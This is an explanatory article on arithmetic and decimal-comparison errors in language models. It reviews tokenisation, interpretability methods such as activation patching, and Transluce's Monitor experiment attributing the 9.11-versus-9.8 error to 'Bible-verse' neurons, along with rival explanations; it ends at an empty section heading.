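# Arithmetic and number-comparison errors in language models, and the claim that models compute with a bag of heuristics

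## How a language model handles numbers, and how its errors are traced

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting what comes next from everything written so far. It learns arithmetic by learning to predict text that contains prices, dates, scores and worked sums, without a programmed routine for addition, and the resulting skill is uneven. Since about 2023, researchers have examined the inner workings of such networks to see how they reach a numerical answer. Several concluded that the networks add by combining many rough rules, or heuristics, which together usually produce the right number, rather than by following a single procedure. This collection of rules is called a "bag of heuristics".

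The problem became widely known in July 2024, when the Chinese television show *Singer 2024* ranked Sun Nan, with 13.8 per cent of the online vote, above Chanté Moore, with 13.11 per cent. Some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number, and one suggested asking an AI. The South China Morning Post reported that the answers were mixed. Two chatbots, Kimi and Baixiaoying, got it wrong at first but corrected themselves when given a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for the steps in writing. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) credits the researchers Bill Yuchen Lin and Riley Goodside with making such comparisons go viral, usually with 9.11 and 9.9. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, counted eight wrong answers from 12 popular models, including GPT-4o. A newspaper tally is weak evidence because the wording of the question may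 decide the outcome. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), which studies the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starts from the hypothesis that the failure on 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the question's format.

Errors in long sums are less well known but have been measured better. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the March 2023 versions) on random additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, such as 8302080 + 3529456. GPT-3.5 got 75.6 per cent right and GPT-4 got 84.4 per cent. When the numbers were written with commas, the scores rose to 97.8 and 98.9 per cent.

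Researchers like to study errors of this kind because new problems are easy to generate and textbooks describe the procedures that a network might have learnt. Each problem also has one right answer, which leaves no room to argue about what the model should have written, as there might be with a legal question.

### What the model receives

A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the network each token's entry number in that vocabulary rather than its characters. The entry number for "226" does not indicate that 226 is next to 227 in numerical order.

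Tokenisers split numbers in different ways. GPT-3's vocabulary gives tokens to frequent strings, so 710 may have its own token while 711 has none, as Singh and Strouse note. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and they split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama use one token per digit. In Llama 3, Meta's open model, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose three Llama 3 models for *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* because a single-token answer comes out in one step, which lets researchers look for it in one place.

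| How the tokeniser cuts | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| Same tokeniser, commas in the text | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| Single digits (PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral) | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 3 · 5 · 2 · 9 · 4 · 5 · 6 | 1 · 1 · 8 · 3 · 1 · 5 · 3 · 6 |

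In the first row, the tokens do not line up because 830 plus 352 is 1182, which has four digits, and the first token of the answer can hold only three. When the answer was longer than both operands and the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 scored 8.25 per cent, and nearly every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse considered such a regular error "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm". But they had access to the models only through OpenAI's interface, which takes in text and returns text, so they could do little more than draw inferences from the outputs.

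*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that "9.11" is usually split into the tokens 9, a point and 11, and "9.9" into 9, a point and 9. It concludes that the model compares the last tokens and ranks 11 above 9. Although the split can be seen in the input, the comparison is a hypothesis about the network, and testing it requires examining the network's internal computations.

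### "226 - 68 =" inside Llama 3

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the main study behind the bag-of-heuristics claim, use the prompt "226 - 68 =" as their running example. In Llama-3-8B, a version with eight billion parameters and 32 layers, it makes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The network looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token, and every layer adds something to the vector at each position:

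vector after the layer = vector before it + *a* + *m*

Here *a* comes from the attention heads, which can fetch information from earlier positions, and *m* comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position, the equals sign, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. One run from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass, and in a successful one "158" has the highest probability.

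The first MLP layer marks properties of the operands. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron there that responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another that responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign: head 21 of layer 16 from the first operand, head 13 of layer 15 from the second, and head 2 of layer 2 from the minus sign. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the vectors succeeds only at the last position. Since the important components in those later layers are all MLPs, the MLPs must be producing the answer.

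An earlier experiment on another model, GPT-J, supports the same conclusion. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) moved internal activity from one question to another. Some pairs of questions had different results, while others, used as a control, had the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. Moving the output of the MLPs around layer 20 changed the prediction strongly when the results differed and far less when they matched, as expected if those MLPs hold the result. Moving the output of attention had a similar effect in both cases, so attention carries the operands.

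Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, instead limited how information could move between token positions. In the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B, they used averages to replace the information each position held about the other tokens' values. They then let the last position attend to earlier positions in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero). Of the problems that the full network had solved, the restricted network still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums of three numbers but only 31 per cent of those of the form A − B + C, so this route does not work for every type of problem. Layers 15 and 16 also contain the two operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues found. Their operator head is in a much earlier layer, but the averaging kept the operator fixed, so the results need not conflict.

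### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of MLP neurons on which the arithmetic studies build. Each neuron has a key, a list of numbers that the network multiplies with the incoming vector. The better the match, the higher the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a value, a second list, which it adds to the running vector in proportion to its activation:

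*m* = Σ activationᵢ × valueᵢ, where activationᵢ = *f*(*x* · keyᵢ)

In the simplest case, *f* sets negative matches to zero. Llama 3 computes the activation from two products instead of one, but uses the value in the same way. The key determines what makes the neuron fire, and the neuron then promotes whatever its value specifies.

To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key, for example, was activated by fragments ending in a time range. The evidence for values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token a value promoted most matched the actual next word of its key's top fragment in at most about 3.5 per cent of cases, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent but too low to be a general rule. In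 the lower layers the match rate was close to zero. They also found that in at least 68 per cent of examples, the top prediction from a layer's summed output differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it.

In Llama-3-8B one neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Put it beside two invented companions, with invented numbers throughout, and the logits might build up like this:

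| Neuron fires when | Activation | Adds to "158" | Adds to "148" | Adds to "168" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| result is between 150 and 180 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| result ends in 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| result is between 140 and 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total logit | | 7 | 4 | 5 |

If these were the only candidates, "158" would get a probability of 84 per cent. None of the three neurons singles it out.

Some studies work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the network. Ideally, each feature stands for one describable thing, such as "ends in 6". Features may not be much easier to interpret than neurons, however. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small advantage for features.

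### Interfering with the network

A neuron may fire on results between 150 and 180 and still have no influence on the answer. Ablation is the bluntest way to check. Setting the first neuron in the table to zero lowers the score for "158" from 7 to 4, tying it with "148", so the neuron looks indispensable. If its activation is instead replaced with its average over many prompts, say 0.5, it adds 0.75 to "158", which still wins with 4.75, so the neuron looks merely helpful. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider averages slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron. They also warn that backup components can compensate when another fails. In one study the backups restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component worth 3 points would show a loss of only 0.9.

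Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "226 - 78 =", where the answer is 148, and store its activity. They then run it on "226 - 68 =", where the answer is 158, with one component, perhaps the head that copies the second operand, set to its stored activity. If the probability of "158" falls from 0.80 to 0.20 and that of "148" rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the component scores (0.55/0.05 + 0.60/0.20)/2 = 7. This measure, which Stolfo and colleagues introduced and Nikankin and colleagues adopted, averages the two relative changes. Patching detects only components that track a difference between the two prompts, so a component that handled only the first operand or the minus sign would score about 0, as would one that played no part in the subtraction.

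For studying errors, copying activations from a run that goes right into one that goes wrong, and seeing which replacement corrects the answer, is more informative than the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. If a correct answer requires two components to work, breaking either one makes the answer wrong, but when both are broken, repairing only one does not correct it.

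Exact patching needs a run for every component on every prompt, and Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each layer. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope, which is how fast the answer's score changes as each activation changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the true effect of changing an activation *a* by δ as *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*), where *M* is the score. The estimate is the slope of *M* at *a*, times δ. For example, if a neuron's activation drops from 2 to 0 and the slope at 2 is 0.5, the estimate is that the score falls by 1. The score may actually fall by 3 if the curve is steeper at lower activations.

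Errors of this size do occur. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). In the GPT-2 tests of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. Naganna and colleagues therefore use attribution only to list 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, which they then patch one by one.

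Once researchers have identified a circuit, the set of components important for a task, they measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit is left working. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by dividing the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If this ratio is 1.0 in the full model, 0.2 when every component's output is replaced by its average, and 0.92 when only the circuit is left intact, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. Their circuit for Llama-3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations.

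A ratio below 1 means that another token has the highest score, so on that prompt the circuit alone would answer wrongly, if narrowly. The 96 per cent figure is therefore not the share of answers that the circuit gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a stricter measure, the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right, so the two kinds of score should not be compared. Even under a single definition, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method change the scores considerably. The choice of prompts also matters. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuit using problems that Llama 3 solves, so it primarily describes how the model succeeds.

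### Memory, heuristic or algorithm

These methods are meant to determine what kind of computation produces an answer, and two-digit addition illustrates the possibilities. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that had memorised them would store "47 + 38" and "85" together as one item in a list. If its training had never included that pair, it would have no stored answer, and its answer would be a guess.

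An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. To add 47 and 38, the school method adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1. The same steps work for sums the person has never seen, and they can be repeated for numbers of any length. If one step is faulty, errors occur in exactly the sums where that step affects the answer.

A heuristic responds to a pattern in the operands and favours every answer that fits it. For example, one rule promotes numbers ending in 5 when the operands end in 7 and 8, and another promotes numbers from 80 to 90 when both operands are around 40. Together they pick out 85, even for a pair absent from training, as long as both patterns cover it. A model that relies on heuristics should therefore do well on new problems that resemble old ones, with scattered failures where a rule misfires or has too little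 effect. Its wrong answers should often have the right last digit or be about the right size. The rules would help little with much longer numbers.

These categories overlap. The school method includes a memorised table of single-digit sums. And if the last-digit rule never failed, and the size rule always narrowed the answer to ten consecutive numbers or fewer, the two rules together would get every two-digit sum right and would meet the definition of an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues deny that Llama 3 has anything so dependable. They describe many overlapping rules that act without a fixed order and sometimes fail.

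The natural way to test whether a model has learned a general algorithm for arithmetic is to give it sums that never appeared in its training data. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to know which sums those are, because the data may contain a good share of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. Longer numbers and unusual wording serve as substitutes. Failure on them is evidence against a general algorithm, though it can also result from how the tokeniser split the digits.

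## The neurons blamed for ranking 9.11 above 9.8

In October 2024 Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a newly founded non-profit research lab, published *Monitor* (2024). It presents a tool of the same name that shows which neurons influenced a model's answer, describes each of them in words, and lets the user switch groups of them off. In one demonstration, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained for chat, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. They blamed the model's error on this question on particular neurons. When they switched off neurons that the tool associated with Bible verses, the model got many more comparisons of this kind right.

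The explanation is plausible because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in the Bible, so a network that partly treats the two numbers as verse references might rank 9.11 higher. But the label "Bible-verse neurons" comes from a chain of automatic steps, and the evidence for it depends on how reliable those steps are.

### Writing a description for every neuron

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons, far too many for people to interpret by reading text fragments, the way Geva and colleagues' students had. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used language models to do the reading instead.

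They began by running Llama on the openings of a million chat conversations and on ten billion tokens of web text, cut into short excerpts. For each neuron, they kept one set of excerpts with the highest activations and another with the most negative, since activations in Llama can be negative as well as positive. The two sets are sometimes related. For example, one neuron had its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its lowest on text about Portland and Puget Sound, in the north-west of the United States.

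Next, they gave 10 to 20 of a neuron's excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, to an explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini they had trained to propose descriptions. They ran it 25 times per neuron because the proposals varied a great deal in quality. For one neuron in the last layer, an explainer's suggestions included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", a description about stability and reliability, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

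To choose between the candidates, Choi and colleagues used another language model, the simulator. It receives a description and a text, but no information about the neuron's real activity, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The scoring texts were 20 fresh excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, included to penalise descriptions so broad that they fit anything. In the example, the list of word fragments scored 0.86 and the other four candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, so the neuron evidently responds to spelling.

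The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, a co-author who could revise them to improve the score. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring, so they repeated the comparison with a simulator that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the size of the scores clearly depends on the simulator. In the comments under *Oversight Assistants*, a post by one of Transluce's founders, a reader worried that the explainer might learn to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly. The founder replied that wording suited to the simulator could raise the score and probably was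 doing so, but that the higher-scoring descriptions had also looked better when the team checked some by hand.

A correlation of 0.61 means that the predictions account for about 37 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.61 squared). That is good enough for finding candidates, but it is weak evidence of what a neuron does on one particular question. Choi and colleagues note that the descriptions come mostly from the text that activates a neuron most, while neurons that matter for an answer sometimes fire at much lower levels, where the description may not hold. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, possibly because of superposition, in which a network packs several unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The label "Bible-verse neuron" therefore means only that GPT-4o-mini described the excerpts that most activated the neuron as Bible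 verses.

### From an answer to a list of suspects

Monitor uses these descriptions to explain a particular answer. For a chosen output token, it gives each neuron an attribution:

attribution = activation × slope of the token's log-probability

The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the slope is 0.1. The attribution is their product, 0.2, so switching the neuron off would lower the log-probability by an estimated 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.50 would drop to about 0.41. In the decimal question, the informative token is the 11 or the 8, since both numbers begin with a 9 and a point.

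This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, and it shares that method's speed and its errors.

The ranked list of neuron descriptions is too long to read easily, so Monitor passes the descriptions to a second language model. Meng and colleagues call this model an AI linter, after the programs that check code for likely faults. It groups descriptions that seem to belong together and flags groups that look out of place. For the decimal question, it found groups about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses.

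Each of these could easily be associated with the digits. Americans write September 11 as 9/11, and 9/8 is an earlier date. Gravity accelerates a falling object at 9.8 metres per second squared. But that association involves only 9.8 and gives no obvious reason to rank it below 9.11, whereas dates and verses both have an order in which 11 follows 8.

In the last step, the intervention, the user types a phrase, and Monitor finds the 500 neurons whose descriptions match it best, about one in 900, and sets their activations to zero. The attribution helps the user think of a phrase, but Monitor selects neurons only by their descriptions, so it can zero neurons that had no influence on the answer and miss influential ones that are poorly described.

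### The Bible-verse test

Correcting the answer to a single question would prove little, because almost any change can flip a model's answer when it is nearly undecided. Meng and colleagues therefore wrote 1,280 questions that compare a number X.Y with a number X.Z, where X runs from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. Two examples are 3.7 versus 3.12 and 9.8 versus 9.11. There are 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 such pairs, which makes four questions per pair.

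| Neurons switched off | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Combined set of concepts | 79% in the authors' table, 77% in their text |

The gain of 21 percentage points from the Bible-verse neurons is about 270 more correct answers, which is too large to be explained by chance. If the 1,280 questions were independent, chance alone would move the score by less than 3 points in 95 cases out of 100. If each pair counted only once, that limit would be 5 to 6 points. The results with random neurons are within that range of the untouched model's score.

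The difference between the two figures for the combined set matters only slightly. If 79 per cent is right, the additional concepts contributed 3 points, and if 77 is right, they contributed 1, which could be noise. Either way, the Bible-verse neurons account for most of the improvement, but not for the whole error, since the model still got 24 per cent of the questions wrong without them.

Switching off this set of neurons changes the answers. It is much less certain that the answers change because the neurons represent Bible verses, and Meng and colleagues list several reasons for caution.

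They note that switching neurons off may have a general quieting effect, which would help regardless of what the neurons represent. Switching off random neurons is meant to rule this out, but it is a rather weak comparison. Neurons with descriptions about chapter and verse are likely to be active on digits and punctuation, while many random neurons may be almost inactive on a question about decimals, so setting them to zero would change little. A fairer comparison would use 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have unrelated descriptions.

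Monitor also sets the neurons to zero, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer using averages. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a small spare-time experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B in which the two methods gave opposite results. Setting one attention head to zero reduced a feature's activity by 57 per cent, while setting it to its average raised the activity by 7 per cent. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and its author warns against relying on the sizes of these effects, but it is still a good reason to repeat the Bible-verse test with averages instead of zeros.

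Another of the authors' cautions is that neurons can have several roles. A neuron that fires on "John 3:16" might also fire on times of day, section headings, football scores or software versions, all of which put two whole numbers on either side of a punctuation mark. If so, the 500 neurons could be a sample of the network's machinery for such pairs of numbers, and the Bible would be merely the most frequent place where the training text contained them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a specifically biblical influence. (The idea that models read decimals as version numbers is one of several rival explanations.)

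The linter also produced clusters that seemed irrelevant, such as one about climbing, which Meng and colleagues mention as a fault of the tool. But a reader could connect even this cluster to the error, because American climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10 and 5.11 in order of increasing difficulty. With half a million descriptions to draw on, a reader can nearly always find a plausible explanation in some cluster, so the clusters can only be a source of hypotheses.

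Finally, the researchers chose the concepts on the same examples that they used for scoring. Trying several phrases and keeping those that work tends to make the best result look better than it would on new questions. This alone is unlikely to produce 21 points. The researchers could easily check for it by choosing the phrases on numbers from 1 to 10 and scoring them on numbers from 11 to 20.

### The shorter decimal is always the right answer

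The design's most serious weakness is that X.Y, the larger number in every pair, is also the shorter one, because Y is a single digit from 6 to 9 and Z is a number from 10 to 13. A program that picked the number with fewer digits would get all 1,280 questions right without comparing the numbers' values.

An intervention can therefore raise the score either by helping the model compare the values of the two numbers or by making it more inclined to name the shorter decimal, whatever their values.

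A rough calculation shows how large a gain the second route could produce. Suppose the model's leaning towards the right answer follows a bell curve across questions. If the model gets 55 per cent right, its average leaning is only 0.13 standard deviations towards the right answer. Shifting its leaning on every question by 0.58 standard deviations towards the shorter decimal would raise the score to 76 per cent, the same as with the Bible-verse neurons switched off, even though the shift contains no information about which number is larger.

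If the untouched model got 90 per cent of pairs right when the longer decimal was larger, as with 9.1 and 9.11, the same push would lower that score to 76 per cent. (The 90 per cent is invented, but a high figure is reasonable to expect, because someone who reads the numbers as verses would also put 9.11 above 9.1.) On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, accuracy would rise only from 72.5 to 76 per cent, so most of the improvement would disappear.

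The published numbers are compatible with no improvement in comparison at all, though this does not prove that the Bible-verse result is an artefact of this sort. Comparing with random neurons does not rule out such an artefact, since there is no reason to expect a random set to push the answers consistently in one direction.

The right control pairs would show whether the model compares values better, merely favours the shorter decimal, or merely stops following verse order, in which the digits after the point count as a whole number. The table shows how each possibility would affect the margin by which the model prefers the right answer.

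| Pair | Larger number | Compares values better | Favours the shorter decimal | Stops following verse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 (the kind tested) | 9.8 | up | up | up |
| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | up or level | down | down |
| 9.8 and 9.05 | 9.8 | up or level | up | down |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | up or level | level | down |

The pair 9.1 and 9.11 is the most useful because it keeps 9.11 but makes it the larger number. If accuracy on such pairs held steady while accuracy on the original pairs rose, that would be strong evidence that the model had become better at comparing numbers. If accuracy on pairs like 9.1 and 9.11 fell, the pair 9.8 and 9.05 would help explain why. Verse 8 comes after verse 5, so a model that had stopped following verse order would lose some of its support for 9.8, while a model biased toward shorter decimals would gain some. The numbers in the last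 pair are the same length, so a bias toward shorter decimals would not affect the answer.

The last column shows what the Bible-verse hypothesis predicts. If the neurons supply a misleading sense of order, switching them off should remove that influence from every pair, including those where it favoured the right number. The model could still answer those pairs correctly if it has another way to compare decimals, but with a smaller margin. It is therefore worth measuring the margins as well as the accuracy, because the margins can change considerably while accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

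### Later work

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of the Bible-verse test. The closest work is *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, the 2025 preprint on the same model. Its author, Gustavo Sandoval of New York University, used Monitor's code to look for neurons that respond to "9.11". He then picked eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. He tried to steer their activity towards the values they had in the correct case, but this never corrected the answer.

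The failure is weak evidence about the Bible-verse neurons. Sandoval chose eight neurons by their activity, whereas Meng and colleagues chose 500 by their descriptions. Most of Sandoval's eight had nearly the same activity in both cases, so steering them from one to the other barely changed them. He concluded that the neurons behind the error also take part in correct comparisons. That is possible, but such a small intervention cannot establish it.

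Another of Sandoval's findings is harder to reconcile with the Bible-verse explanation. The model reportedly answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" wrongly when the question came in the official chat format or after the letter Q, but correctly when it was simply followed by the word "Answer". The digits are the same in each version, so if they call up Bible verses in one, they presumably do so in the others. The verses could then be at most part of the cause, and something about the format must determine whether they lead to the wrong answer. Sandoval looked in the attention heads for what makes the difference.

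His numbers need care, however, because an appendix describes the wording with Q and A as the one the model gets right, which contradicts the main text. He also reports 1,000 trials per format at a setting where the model always picks its most probable token. Repeating a question at that setting should give the same answer every time, so the repetitions add no real evidence, and it is hard to see how the chat format could have produced an error rate of 95 per cent. When he tried other numbers in the question-and-answer format, the model got 8.7 and 8.12 right but failed on 10.9 and 10.11. Both pairs are within the range Meng and colleagues tested, and this mixed result is at least consistent with their 55 per cent. In all five of his pairs the shorter decimal is the larger number, so his experiments cannot distinguish better comparison from a preference for short decimals either.

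In a comment on the letter that launched Transluce, a user of Monitor described an error much like the decimal one. The user asked Llama how many rs there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This suggests that Monitor can turn up useful leads on other errors, but it is only one question, chosen by someone who was looking for a fix, and there was no comparison with suppressing random neurons.

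Transluce has later described its findings less cautiously than it did in the original write-up. *Oversight Assistants* says the neuron descriptions helped to debug "why so many models believe that 9.11 is larger than 9.8", but the Bible-verse experiment was on one model. The same post gives a sensible standard for claims about causes, under which researchers should change the supposed cause and check that the effect follows, then list the alternative explanations and design experiments to tell them apart. Transluce has done the first step, but the work on alternative explanations is mostly missing. Other researchers have continued to attribute the error to different causes. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, for example, attributes it to tokenisation.

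A later method from some of the same researchers would allow a better test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use gradients to find influential MLP neurons, but they assemble these into a circuit and check that intervening on it controls the model's behaviour. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough. On questions that require finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by steering them. Researchers could apply this method to 9.8 and 9.11, choosing neurons by their effect on the answer and reading their descriptions afterwards. The biblical explanation would have much firmer support if the neurons found on the original pairs had descriptions about chapter and verse, and also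 shifted the model's answers on the control pairs in the direction expected from verse order.

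## Competing explanations of the decimal-comparison error

Bible verses are one of several possible explanations for why a model ranks 9.11 above 9.8. The simplest alternative is that the model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, so 11 counts as larger than 8. It might also treat the numbers as software versions or dates, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. The tokeniser might cause the error by splitting the text in an unhelpful place. Or the network might represent the magnitudes correctly but fail to use them when it answers.

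The whole-number rule has the most direct evidence, though there is little of it. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to use search and code, prints the steps that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote when comparing 9.11 and 9.8. The model wrote that the whole parts are the same, compared .11 with .8, and picked .11 because 11 is greater than 8. This is one transcript, chosen to contrast with a better-trained model, and it shows the rule only in written reasoning. A model that answers without writing out steps may arrive at 9.11 in another way.

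The evidence for the version-number explanation shows only that models have learned the convention. *SemVerBench* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell if a given software version satisfies a given constraint. The models applied the simple forms of the rules perfectly but misapplied harder ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether learning these rules interferes with comparing decimals.

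The tokenisation explanation in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* depends on 11 being a single token. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) note in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so the model that wrote "11 is greater than 8" never received 11 as one token. Tokenisation may still affect how often the error occurs, as it does with long sums, but the error can occur without a token for 11.

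The table of error rates for six models in an appendix to *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* is best ignored. It lists a rate of 100 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a token for 11, and 25 per cent for the chat version of Mistral-7B, which splits numbers into digits. But the appendix reports ten runs per model, and ten runs cannot produce a rate of 25 per cent.

### What each explanation predicts

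Some of these explanations predict different answers for the four pairs of numbers below. The table shows which number a model would call larger if it followed each rule strictly.

| Rule | 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.8 and 9.08 | 9.1 and 9.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comparison | 9.8 | 9.80 | 9.8 | equal |
| Digits after the point as a whole number | 9.11 | 9.80 | equal | 9.10 |
| Software versions or Bible verses | 9.11 | 9.80 | equal | 9.10 |
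| Dates (month, then day) | 9.11 | no such date | equal | 9.10 |
| Last token, with 11 as one token | 9.11 | 9.80 | equal, if 08 counts as 8 | 9.10 |
| Last token, with one token per digit | 9.8 | 9.11 | equal | 9.1 |
| More digits means larger | 9.11 | no preference | 9.08 | 9.10 |
| Right magnitudes, not used | either | either | either | either |

The question has to allow "equal" as an answer, since otherwise the model must pick a number even where the rule gives a tie.

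The pair 9.80 and 9.11 is the most useful for ruling out explanations. It has the same values as the original pair, so a model that represents the magnitudes correctly and errs only in producing the answer should do equally badly on both. A model that compares the decimal digits as whole numbers should get the new pair right, because 80 is greater than 11. The pair 9.8 and 9.08 then separates a model that compares whole numbers from one that counts digits.

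The whole-number, version, verse and single-token explanations predict the same answers in every column, so scores on these pairs cannot distinguish them. This is expected, since people order versions and verses by comparing whole numbers. The explanations differ on where the model learnt this order and what triggers its use.

If a model also ranks 9.312 above 9.45, it is not just recalling dates or Bible verses, because no month has 312 days and no chapter has 312 verses. It could still have learnt the order from them and extended it to other numbers. To separate the whole-number explanation from the single-token one, researchers could put spaces between the digits, much as Singh and Strouse used commas to change how the tokeniser split long sums.

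None of the rules strictly fits the few published results. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the question-and-answer format, correctly compared 7.85 with 7.9 and 3.4 with 3.25, as well as 8.7 with 8.12. The whole-number rule gets all three pairs wrong. Besides whatever produces the error, the model must have some process that compares decimals correctly, and which of the two determines the answer varies from pair to pair.

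### The same mistake in schoolchildren

Pupils new to decimals may also say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, because 11 is larger than 8. Teachers call this mistake "longer is larger". Education researchers treat it as a form of whole-number bias, the habit of applying whole-number rules to fractions and decimals. *MalruleLib* (2026), which turns pupils' mathematical misconceptions into programs, cites a 2005 review of this bias by Ni and Zhou.

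The name covers two habits. Some pupils compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, while others may pick the longer string as the larger number. Comparing 9.8 with 9.08 distinguishes the two habits in both children and models, because the first habit makes the numbers equal and the second makes 9.08 larger.

Children make the same error without using a tokeniser, so familiarity with whole numbers is enough to produce it. The whole-number rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for models too.

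The similarity to children's errors does not show that models make them for the same reason. Children learn whole numbers first and extend what they know to decimals, whereas a language model is trained on text that mixes prices, dates, verses and version numbers. A pupil who holds the rule should also apply it fairly consistently, so a teacher can diagnose it from a short list of pairs. Llama's answers vary with the pair and the wording of the question. Even Qwen's childlike justification is weak evidence of a childlike cause, because the model may have learnt that sort of explanation from text written by or about people who make the mistake.

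### How networks compare numbers correctly

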